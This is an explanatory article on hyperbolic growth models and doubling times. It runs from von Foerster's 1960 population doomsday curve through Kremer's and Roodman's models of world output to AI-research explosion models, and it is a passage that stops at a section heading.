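# Hyperbolic growth models, real economic output and doubling times

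## Growth rates, doubling times and the idea of a finite date

A hyperbolic growth model describes a quantity whose percentage growth rate rises as it gets larger. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Researchers have fitted such curves to thousands of years of world population and economic output, and some now use them to think about what would happen if AI systems did the research that improves AI.

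The best-known case is world population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve went to infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, which corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, who worked on cybernetics at the University of Illinois, was also born on a 13 November, and *Ingenious* (UIAA, 2020), a profile for the university's alumni, describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek.

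Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth. As numbers rise, members of the population compete for food and space, and the growth curve flattens into an S, roughly as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that human growth might instead speed up, because people communicate and can form coalitions, and a bigger coalition may cope better with nature. They let the growth rate rise with population size raised to some power, and estimated the power from the data. It was about 1.01, which means that the growth rate roughly doubles when the population doubles. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7% (root mean square), a close fit for two thousand years of patchy records.

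They also argued that the date could be trusted. With the same equation and the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own extrapolation ran only 4% beyond the last observation in calendar time, but calendar time is a poor measure here. On the fitted curve, population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many doublings had to fit into the remaining 69 years. The curve does no better when extended backwards. It reaches a single human being about 200 billion years ago, which, as they pointed out, was roughly eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

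The forecast date has passed, and the population is still finite. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), using United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year. The US Census Bureau's estimate, reported in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026), is 8.2 billion. The forecast's stated margin of error runs to 2032, but its failure is already clear. Population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the forecast appeared, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an essay for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, uses older data and puts the peak at 2.1% in 1968.

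The forecast looked accurate for a surprisingly long time. The 1960 formula implies growth of only about 1.6% for 1963, and the real population was growing faster than that, so it moved ahead of the forecast. For 1987 the formula gives about 4.7 billion people, and there were 5 billion. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993. Either way, the forecast held up for some thirty years after the growth rate had turned down, so comparing population totals would have hidden a problem that was already visible in the growth rate. For 2022 the formula gives more than 40 billion people, but the actual population was 8 billion.

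Population growth slowed because women had fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would bring the average family down to a little over two children. Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research says in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* that the average number of children per woman has since fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2. In *The World Population Singularity*, Downey credits better harvests and the public health and education that followed, saying that parents chose to have fewer children once their children were likely to survive. The UN now expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so it may never double again.

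### Real output and its growth rate

World economic growth has not slowed nearly as much as population growth, so the economy has to be considered too. A measure of its size is needed first to work out what hyperbolic growth would mean for the economy.

Real output is the value of the goods and services that people produce in a year, adjusted for changes in the general price level. If a bakery sells the same hundred loaves at twice last year's price, its revenue doubles but its real output doesn't change. Gross world product, or GWP, is the real output of the whole world. Roodman's GWP series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard estimate of a subsistence living in 1990 dollars. The series ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

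That first entry shows how much of the ancient record is population under another name. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so nearly all growth in GWP was growth in the number of people. Only in the last two centuries have the two series come apart, and it is the modern stretch, where output per person rises year after year, that makes GWP worth studying separately. (How well statisticians remove price changes when the goods themselves keep changing is a further difficulty, and it matters more when AI is one of the goods.)

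The growth rate is the percentage by which real output rises from one year to the next. The International Monetary Fund expects world output to grow 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025 (Khaleej Times, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to grow to twice its size. At a constant 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years. An economy of 100 would grow to 130 after one year, 169 after two and 220 after three. For any constant annual rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

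Writers on AI and the economy often use "explosive growth" to mean GWP growth above 30% a year, although some use it for any growth that keeps speeding up. GWP growth has not come close to 30% in any year of the modern record.

Sources disagree slightly because they define the growth rate differently. Our World in Data's *World population growth* and some other sources report a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of the ratio of this year's figure to last year's, rather than the annual percentage increase. The difference is minor at 3%, where output doubles in 23.1 years at a continuous rate and 23.4 at an annual rate. It matters more at 30%, where the doubling times are 2.3 and 2.6 years.

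By Roodman's figures, GWP doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. If it kept growing at the IMF's rate for 2026, the next doubling would take nearly 23 years. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different compilers and 2026 is a year of war and expensive oil, but it gives no sign that doublings of world output are getting shorter.

### Linear, exponential and superexponential growth

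A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year. Ten more houses a year is a large gain for a village of twenty houses but a trivial one for a city. As the total rises, the percentage growth rate therefore falls, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. According to Downey, world population has grown in roughly this way since 1950.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year, which gives it a fixed doubling time. Exponential growth can be very slow, although people often use the word loosely for anything fast. A savings account that earns 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double.

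When the percentage growth rate keeps rising, growth is superexponential and doubling times shrink. The long history of GWP looks like this pattern. Roodman's series doubled about 15.5 times from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Evenly spaced doublings would have taken about 775 years each, but the last one took 19.

The table shows three quantities that start at the same size and first double after 24 years. In the superexponential column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This column uses a hyperbola very close to the one von Foerster and colleagues fitted.

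| Doubling | Linear (years) | Exponential (years) | Superexponential: a hyperbola (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| From 2 to 4 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| From 4 to 8 | 96 | 24 | 6 |
| From 8 to 16 | 192 | 24 | 3 |
| Total so far | 360 | 96 | 45 |
| All later doublings together | no limit | no limit | 3 |

The finite date comes from the bottom right-hand cell. The intervals 24, 12, 6, 3 and so on continue forever, but their sum never exceeds 48 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period, and the year they converge on is the blow-up date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

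Doubling times can keep shrinking without the quantity ever reaching infinity at a finite date. Suppose successive doublings took 24 years, then 12, 8, 6, 4.8 and so on, with the nth doubling taking 24/n years. The sum of these times grows without limit, so the quantity accelerates forever but is never infinite on any particular date. A finite date requires doubling times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. This always happens in hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate is proportional to some positive power of the quantity's size. Evidence that growth has sped up is therefore not enough to establish a finite date.

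"Doubling time" is also ambiguous when the growth rate changes. It can mean the time a doubling would take if the current rate stayed constant, or the time the curve actually takes to double. Downey's hyperbolic fit to population, which goes to infinity in 2100, shows how much the two can differ. He gives a doubling time of 1,455 years for the year 0, which assumes that year's growth rate stays constant. His curve actually doubles by the year 1050, because growth speeds up. From here on, "doubling time" means the time that actually elapses unless otherwise noted.

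### What a blow-up date could mean for output

Downey found his curve by trial and error and reported that he could find no earlier proposal of the kind, although *Science* had published one about sixty years before. Two people independently reached nearly the same formula, which is mild evidence that it suits the data but not evidence for a particular finite date. The fit in *Science* gives 2026, Downey's gives 2100, and Roodman's, which uses GWP instead of population, gives 2047.

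Taken literally, all of these dates are impossible because output cannot be infinite, and most people who build such models know this. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a mathematical study of AI systems that speed up their own development, that the researchers whose equation they borrow treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down, not as a forecast. But a model that fails at its blow-up date can still be right about the decades before it, as the 1960 curve more or less was until the 1990s. If a hyperbola is useful, it is for the doublings it predicts before the breakdown. What does a growth model with a blow-up date imply about how fast real output will double, and should anyone believe that prediction?

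Writers on the subject hold several main views. One is that growth has followed a single law of acceleration throughout human history, because larger economies produce more ideas and therefore grow faster, and that the slower growth of recent decades is a departure from this law. A second view, which follows the economist Robin Hanson, is that there have been a few long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, such as farming and industry, each of which gave way fairly abruptly to a faster one. A third is that the acceleration was real but has ended, that the leading economies now grow at a roughly constant rate, and that the older record gives no reason to expect this rate to change.

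The fourth view is that falling birth rates did break the old loop, in which more output fed more people and more people had more ideas, but that AI could restore it by letting money buy researchers directly. Alexander (2019) raised this possibility in *1960* when explaining why von Foerster's singularity never came.

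## How a hyperbola is converted into doubling times

A hyperbola's doubling times can be calculated from two numbers, the acceleration exponent B and the number of years left before the blow-up date t*. The algebra takes only a few lines and is the same whether the curve describes population, world output or the quality of AI software. It is harder to decide which two values to use and how far along the curve to trust the result.

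### From the growth law to the next doubling

In a hyperbolic model, output Y changes according to

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

where s is a constant that depends on the units. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, writes von Foerster's population equation in this form. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate:

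g = s × Y^B

If B is 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. If B is 0.55, its growth rate rises by 46%. If B is 0, size has no effect on the growth rate and growth is exponential.

The finite date is easiest to see in Y^(−B), which is 1/Y when B is 1. The hyperbola tabulated earlier, with doubling times of 24, 12 and 6 years, reaches 1, 2, 4 and 8 in years 0, 24, 36 and 42. In those years 1/Y is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so it falls by 1/48 every year. Falling by the same amount each year, it reaches zero in year 48, and 1/Y can only be zero if Y is infinite.

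The same thing happens for any positive B. Differentiating Y^(−B) gives −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt, and substituting the growth law leaves −sB, a constant. So Y^(−B) falls in a straight line and hits zero at t*:

Y^(−B) = sB × (t* − t)

Since g = s × Y^B, the growth rate depends only on B and the time left:

g = 1 / (B × (t* − t))

In other words, the growth rate, the exponent and the years remaining always multiply to 1, and any two of them fix the third. Halving the time left doubles the growth rate, whatever the value of B. (This g is a continuous rate.)

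When Y doubles, Y^(−B) shrinks to 2^(−B) times its old value. The time left is proportional to Y^(−B), so it shrinks by the same factor. The next doubling therefore takes

(1 − 2^(−B)) × (t* − t)

years, and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Every doubling uses up the same share of whatever time remains. That share is half when B is 1, about 32% when B is 0.55 and only 7% when B is 0.1.

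Notation varies between authors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, uses a single exponent r = 1 + B, so r = 1 is exponential growth.

### Roodman's line as a sequence of doublings

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from gross world product since 10,000 BCE. His data end in 2019, 28 years before his median blow-up date of 2047. The implied growth rate for 2019 is 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. The first doubling takes 32% of the 28 years, or 8.9 years, and each later doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the one before.

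| Doubling after 2019 | Growth rate at its start | Length (years) | Ends around | GWP at its end (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.5% | 8.9 | 2028 | $147 trillion |
| 2nd | 9.5% | 6.1 | 2034 | $294 trillion |
| 3rd | 14% | 4.1 | 2038 | $589 trillion |
| 4th | 20% | 2.8 | 2041 | $1.2 quadrillion |
| 5th | 30% | 1.9 | 2043 | $2.4 quadrillion |
| 6th | 44% | 1.3 | 2044 | $4.7 quadrillion |
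| 7th | 64% | 0.9 | 2045 | $9.4 quadrillion |

On this curve, annual growth passes the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth in 2040, about seven years before the blow-up date. By then GWP is nearly thirteen times its 2019 level. After the seventh doubling, output per person would be roughly $1 million a year in 1990 dollars, compared with less than $10,000 in 2019.

Roodman's essay gives points on his line that can be used to check the conversion. GWP on the line is $500 trillion ten years before t* and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Starting from the actual GWP of $73.6 trillion in 2019, the formulas give about $480 trillion and $31.5 quadrillion, both within 5% of his figures. Between his two points, the time left shrinks tenfold and output grows about 61-fold, so the exponent B is log 10 divided by log 61, or 0.56. Eleven months after the second point, when the time left has shrunk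 roughly tenfold again, his figure is $1.9 quintillion, about 61 times larger again.

These doubling times are less certain than they look in the table. The 95% confidence range for the median blow-up year extends 16 years in either direction. With B kept at 0.55, the first doubling would take 3.8 years if the blow-up year were 2031 and 13.9 years if it were 2063.

The line also overstates recent growth. It passes close to actual GWP in 2019, but it implies that the doubling ending that year took 13 years, whereas in Roodman's data it took 19. Growth over those 19 years averaged about 3.6% a year, not much more than half the rate the line implies for 2019. Even a blow-up date of 2063 would imply 4.1%. A curve can therefore fit the size of the economy well but be badly wrong about its growth rate, which determines doubling times.

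### Starting from today's growth rate

Alternatively, one can calculate the blow-up date from the observed growth rate. World output now grows at roughly 3% a year, which puts the date 61 years away if the exponent B is 0.55. Had growth been 3% in 2019, the date would have been 2080 instead of 2047. Getting a date of 2047 from 3% growth in 2019 would require a B of about 1.2, more than ten standard errors above Roodman's estimate.

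The next table starts from 3% growth (as a continuous rate) and varies only the exponent.

| B | Next doubling (years) | Fifth doubling (years) | Years until growth passes 30% | Years until blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 23.1 | 23.1 | never | never |
| 0.1 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 295 | 333 |
| 0.55 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 54 | 61 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 30 | 33 |

Raising B from 0.1 to 1 shortens the next doubling by a quarter but cuts the time until blow-up by a factor of ten, moving the date from about 2360 to about 2060. Growth has little time to change during a single doubling, so all four curves stay fairly close together at first. The blow-up date also depends on every later acceleration, and those compound.

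This would matter less if researchers agreed on B. Von Foerster and colleagues put B at about 1 for population. The economist Kremer (1993) found 1.22 using population estimates going back a million years, according to Roodman. At 3% growth, Kremer's value would give a blow-up in 27 years. But these exponents are for population and can't simply be applied to output, which grew faster than population once incomes began to rise.

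Tracking the growth rate is a better way to estimate B than timing the next doubling. Starting from 3%, growth should reach 6% after output doubles once if B is 1, 4.4% if B is 0.55 and 3.2% if B is 0.1. A rise to 3.2% would be much harder to notice than a rise to 6%, because 0.2 percentage points over two decades is smaller than the difference between the IMF's growth figures for 2025 and 2026.

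A small B also makes the average time to blow-up a poor summary. The time to blow-up is 1/(B × g), which becomes enormous as B approaches zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks that B is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and growth is 3% a year. The median time to blow-up is then 67 years, but it has a one-in-ten chance of being more than 333 years and a one-in-a-hundred chance of being more than 3,333. Very long times are likely enough to make the mean infinite. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their model of AI software. If the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, the mean waiting time is infinite, even though a blow-up is certain for every positive exponent. So even a forecaster who is sure that there will be a singularity may have no finite expected date for it, but can still give a median.

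All of this assumes that the growth rate follows a power of output, and the data may not be able to confirm that either. Ord gives a test that works for other growth laws. For each small gain in size, take the time that the curve needs to make it, and add up these times all the way to infinity. If f(Y) is the speed of growth at size Y, the total is

t* − t = ∫ dY / f(Y), from the present Y to infinity

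and there is a blow-up date only if this total is finite. For f(Y) = sY^(1+B), it is finite whenever B is above zero. For Y × log Y, it is infinite. Growth under that law is doubly exponential, which means that it outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity.

A hyperbola multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor each time output doubles, while Ord's alternative adds a fixed number of percentage points. If growth again starts at 3% and B is 0.55, the hyperbola raises it to 4.4% after one doubling and 6.4% after two. If each doubling instead adds 1.4 percentage points, growth rises to 4.4% and then 5.8%. The first two doublings take about 19 and 13 years on the hyperbola and about 19 and 14 on Ord's curve. After more than thirty years of acceleration, an observer would have trouble telling the two curves apart, but only the hyperbola reaches infinity, which it does within another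 thirty years.

Economists have built some growth models that blow up at a finite date and others that do not. Roodman recounts that the demographer Ronald Lee proposed a model of population and technology in 1988 whose solutions were double exponentials, with no finite date. Kremer adapted it a few years later, basing the growth equations on the reinvestment of output, as standard economic models do, and this made a blow-up possible again. In both models people produce technology and technology supports more people, but the form of the equations determines whether this feedback leads to a blow-up at a finite date.

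### Three meanings of "doubling time"

Even when the exponent and the growth law are settled, a statement such as "it doubles every 4.5 months" can lead to several dates. Li and colleagues work through this ambiguity for a model of AI software from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper by Alan Chan and others published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The paper argues that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months.

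The growing quantity is software quality. The acceleration exponent B is λ − β, where λ measures how strongly research responds to more effort and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so B is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the last. The initial doubling time is 4.5 months, a figure that can refer to three different starting speeds.

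| What "4.5 months" means | Growth rate at the start (per month) | Actual first doubling (months) | Blow-up (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to double if the quantity keeps gaining the same absolute amount each month | 22.2% | 2.7 | 11.5 |
| Time to double if the percentage growth rate stays constant | 15.4% | 3.9 | 16.7 |
| Time the accelerating curve actually takes to double | 13.5% | 4.5 | 19.0 |

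Under the first meaning, growth continues from its present level along a straight line, under the second along an exponential, and under the third along the hyperbola itself. A straight line grows the slowest of the three, so software that would double in 4.5 months along a straight line must already be improving quickly, and the first meaning therefore gives the earliest blow-up date. The third gives the latest date because some of the acceleration happens within the 4.5 months.

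Starting at 4.5 months and repeatedly multiplying by 0.76 works only under the third meaning. As Li and colleagues describe it, GovAI's calculation does this for nine doublings, which take about 17 months. This is close to the 16.7 months in the middle row only by coincidence, because 17 months is the time to a 512-fold improvement, while 16.7 months is the time to infinity for a curve that starts slightly faster.

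The same misreading is possible with world output. At 3% growth, the usual calculation, which assumes a constant rate, gives a doubling time of 23 years. With B at 0.55, this corresponds to a blow-up in 61 years. Even with correct arithmetic, someone who treated the 23 years as the actual length of the next doubling would get 73 years, and someone who treated them as a straight-line figure would get 42.

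It is also easy to confuse two definitions of r. Li and colleagues use r for the returns ratio λ/β, which is 1.386 here, while Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, which is 1.39 for the same model. The two values nearly coincide because β is close to 1, and they would differ more if β were further from 1. Under both definitions, growth is exponential when r equals 1 and hyperbolic when r is larger, which makes them even easier to mix up.

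### How to read the infinity

Ord accepts that a hyperbola will probably stop matching reality some time before t*, and notes that exponential growth has a similar limitation. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until crowding slows them down. The exponential still describes the early hours well, because the crowding term in the true equation is too small to matter then.

The comparison also suggests that the early doublings are more usable than the later ones. Suppose world output follows Roodman's line from 2019 but has a ceiling at a hundred times its 2019 level, and growth falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling. The first doubling then takes 9.0 years instead of 8.9, and the fifth takes 2.5 years instead of 1.9. The seventh never finishes, because it would end above the ceiling, and output never becomes infinite, so there is no blow-up date. A forecaster who doesn't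 know about the ceiling can still get the early doublings about right, provided that the growth law itself is right.

Ord points out that a hyperbola might fit over a small stretch of calendar time but a very large range of capabilities. The nine doublings in the software calculation take 17.3 of the 19 months before the blow-up, and the ninth alone takes about 16 days. If the model failed two months before its singularity, it would still have described a more than 200-fold improvement. The calculation doesn't show that the model would hold for that long, and Li and colleagues say that their dates are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

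The infinity may also hint at what comes next. In physics, an infinite answer often means that an equation has left something out. Roodman quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had fitted similar curves to population and output and regard a singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, comparable to a phase transition. The growth equation leaves out, for example, the time people take to adopt an innovation. It treats progress as infinitely many tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. On Roodman's line, output doubles in less than a year from late 2043 onwards, but many power stations and factories take longer than that to build.

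The equation also leaves out anything that growth might use up. Roodman ran a simulation in which the economy depletes a stock of natural resources. Output took off as before, exhausted the resources, and then collapsed. He therefore takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of the last two centuries implies, and that output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or fall. On this reading, the doublings of 8.9 and 6.1 years at the start of the line matter more as forecasts than the year 2047. They are far enough from the singularity for the omitted factors to be small, and anyone can compare them with actual growth.

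## The view that one law of acceleration runs through history

Those early doublings are worth watching for only if the growth law behind them is real. The argument for that law starts with the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, which economists call being nonrival. A farmer who lends out a plough has to do without it, but he can explain how to build one and lose nothing. Inventing the plough also takes no more work if a million people will use it than if a thousand will. If more people come up with more ideas, and everyone can use all of them, technology should improve faster in a larger population.

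Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined the idea that more people produce more new technology with Thomas Malthus's claim that technology limits how many people can live. From these he derived what von Foerster and colleagues had assumed, that the population growth rate rises with population size.

### How subsistence and ideas produce a hyperbola

In Kremer's model, output Y depends on technology A and on a population p that works a fixed amount of land:

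Y = A × p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each additional worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person is therefore A × p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.

Population rises when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Kremer first assumes that this happens instantly, so that income never leaves the subsistence level ȳ. The population that technology can support is then

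p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology increases the population but doesn't make people richer. If α is 2/3, population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms.

Each person is also equally likely to invent something, however many others there are. Twice as many people make twice as many inventions, so technology grows at the rate g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

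growth rate of population = g/(1−α) × p

This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1.

The law applies to the whole area across which ideas can spread, not to single countries. When Kremer wrote, Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it could use inventions from at least as many people as Zaire could.

### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the law on 37 population growth rates, starting with an estimated 125,000 early humans in 1 million BC and ending with the 5.3 billion people of 1990. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people (standard error 0.03). If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, population size would not have predicted subsequent growth. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the law requires, and accounts for 92% of the variation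 in growth rates.

That last figure depends heavily on a few fast-growing recent decades. When Kremer reran the regression with more weight on long periods, where random ups and downs average out, the slope hardly changed, at 0.50, but the line accounted for only 62% of the variation. The acceleration is plain even without the modern figures. On Kremer's data, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. At those rates, population doubles in about 95,000, 1,900 and 950 years respectively.

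The exponent is less certain. Kremer's figure of 1.22 comes from the weighted data up to 1960. Adding the next two decades lowers it to 1.03. Without the weights, the same two periods give 0.91 and 1.43. Kremer advises treating all four estimates with caution, because a wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

Regressions like these can't show that people caused the acceleration. Each invention may instead have made the next one easier, with population growing as a result. Kremer calculates that technology's growth rate would then have to rise about eightfold whenever its level doubled. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything like that much.

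The full version of the model also predicts that the law will stop holding. Population takes time to grow, so as technology speeds up, population falls behind and income rises above subsistence. Eventually, parents become well enough off that they have fewer children. From then on, population no longer tracks technology, and the model no longer implies hyperbolic growth. At today's 8.3 billion people, Kremer's line would give population growth of over 4% a year, about five times the actual rate. The model explains that gap, but only by limiting the law to the centuries when most people lived near subsistence.

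### Regions cut off from one another

Kremer also tested the idea on regions separated by rising seas. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island nearby. If all of them began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors, so their technology should have advanced faster.

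By 1500, the five regions ranked in technology by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farms and calendars, and then by mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmania came fourth. Its people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometres of land, came last, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area had no bearing on technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

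Kremer also tried to predict each region's population density. He chose the value of g/(1−α) that gives the right density for the Old World and applied it to the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

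The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are about right, but the Americas held six times as many people as predicted. The fitted value is also more than six times the one from the population regressions. At that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity around 1573. Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC.

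So the ranking is better evidence than the densities, though it is based on only five cases. A large landmass also has advantages besides more inventors, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate. Still, anyone who believes that technology advances at its own pace regardless of population has to explain why the smallest places did worst.

### From population to output

If the law holds only while people live near subsistence, it has little bearing on the present. Those who think it still applies look at output instead of population, because a richer society can pay for more research even if its population hasn't grown.

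The economist Bradford DeLong compiled estimates of world output going back a million years. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, analyzed this series in *Historical economic growth trends* and found that each time the economy doubles, the amount it adds each year rises by a factor of 2^1.5 to 2^1.75. This puts B between 0.5 and 0.75, whereas exponential growth would give a factor of 2. The estimated date of the blow-up depends on which era's growth is used. It is somewhere from 1700 to 2000 based on growth between the years 0 and 500, about 2100 based on growth between 500 and 1000, and the late twentieth century based on growth from 1300 to 1950.

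AI Impacts leaves open whether growth sped up because the economy was larger or because there were more people. Before 1800 the two rose together, so data from that period can hardly separate their effects. They have since diverged, and if population was the cause, it would already have stopped speeding up growth.

Roodman chose GWP over population because he considers output a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. He preferred to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because earlier figures are mostly conjecture and partly because, before humans developed language some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, a new way of making a handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. To estimate GWP, he multiplied population figures, largely from the same sources Kremer used, by estimates of output per person, mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Where Maddison has no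 figure, as for most of antiquity, Roodman assumed that income rose in step with population. He also gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

### What randomness adds to the curve

A fitted hyperbola treats history as a smooth path with errors scattered around it. But the Black Death was more than an error of measurement. It left a smaller economy, which then grew from a lower base. Roodman therefore built the shocks into the growth equation. Informally, it reads

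growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where δ is a constant rate of decay or natural increase. A plague or an early invention changes Y, and so changes all the growth that comes after it. The equation also copes with observations 5,000 years apart at one end of the series and nine at the other, and it gives proper margins of error. In simulated histories whose true exponent Roodman knew, his method's estimates of B varied by about 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. He generated those histories with his own equation, though, which gave his method an advantage.

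He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable. Among twenty simulated histories that start from the GWP of 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE, but almost all explode eventually. When he started from the GWP of 2019 instead, the probability of no explosion ever was about 1 in 10^69, and the median explosion date was 2047, plus or minus 16 years.

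Random shocks fail to remove the blow-up because they grow more slowly than the accelerating part of growth. The accelerating part rises in proportion to Y^B, and the shocks rise only with its square root, so when the accelerating part is a hundred times larger, the shocks are only ten times larger. A run of bad luck can delay takeoff for millennia in a small ancient economy. Shocks to an economy the size of today's can still change the date of the blow-up, but they have almost no chance of reversing growth.

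Roodman chose this square-root rule because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history has been. The figure of 1 in 10^69 depends on this rule and on the assumption that B and the other parameters never change, which excludes the most obvious way for the acceleration to end. The 16-year margin covers uncertainty in the estimates, but not doubt about the equation.

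Changing the data shows how firm the results are.

| Data used | B | Median blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with past GWP lowered according to its uncertainty | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with past GWP raised according to its uncertainty | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
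| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's figures from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures barely matter, but choosing yearly or ten-yearly figures for the modern period moves the date by 19 years in the million-year series, which is more than the stated margin. With yearly figures, that series also implies a 97.8% chance that growth among early humans would never take off. Roodman suspects that it is too much to expect the same parameters to hold before and after the origin of language.

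B stays between about 0.4 and 0.65 throughout, close to the range that AI Impacts found by a cruder method. The two results are not independent, since they use many of the same historical estimates.

### How the model does against its own past

Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BCE. He had fitted the model to the same data, which weakens this result, so he also ran a stricter test. For each of 14 dates since 1600, he fitted the model only to earlier observations, simulated many paths forward, and found the percentile at which actual GWP fell. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

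GWP in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the model's projected paths from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier spurt. By chance alone, three such results in a row would occur somewhere among 14 dates about 1% of the time. But all four figures from 1990 to 2019 were lower than the model projected, and Roodman dates the shortfall from 1960 in the technical paper.

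Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the equation omits something persistent. It includes the size of the economy but not its recent growth rate, so decades of slower growth affect the next forecast only through the level of output at the end of them. A forecast made with the curve today is therefore likely to overestimate growth, at least at first.

Growth since the fit supports this. If output had followed the fitted path, which reaches infinity in 2047, it would be 69% larger in 2026 than in 2019 and growing by nearly 9% a year. Growth of 3.5% a year, which is more than the IMF expects for 2026, would have added only 27%. The predicted date has also moved later, since the median blow-up was 31 years away with data up to 2000 and still 28 years away nineteen years later.

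For the nineteenth century, the model erred in the other direction. A forecaster using it in 1700 would have expected more acceleration than most people then could have imagined, and would still have guessed too low. The test is evidence against the 2047 date, but not against the idea that growth rates can change a great deal, since one of the model's errors was to underestimate the industrial revolution.

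The claim to a single law is also weakened by the equation's poor fit to output per person, both for the world and for France, which Roodman used to represent the richest economies. His estimates of B were 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, and the median simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. For population alone, B is close to the figure for GWP, but the blow-up moves to 2175. Much of the equation's success with GWP therefore comes from its fit to population, and it does worst on output per person, the part of growth that matters most now.

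### Why theory still allows an explosion

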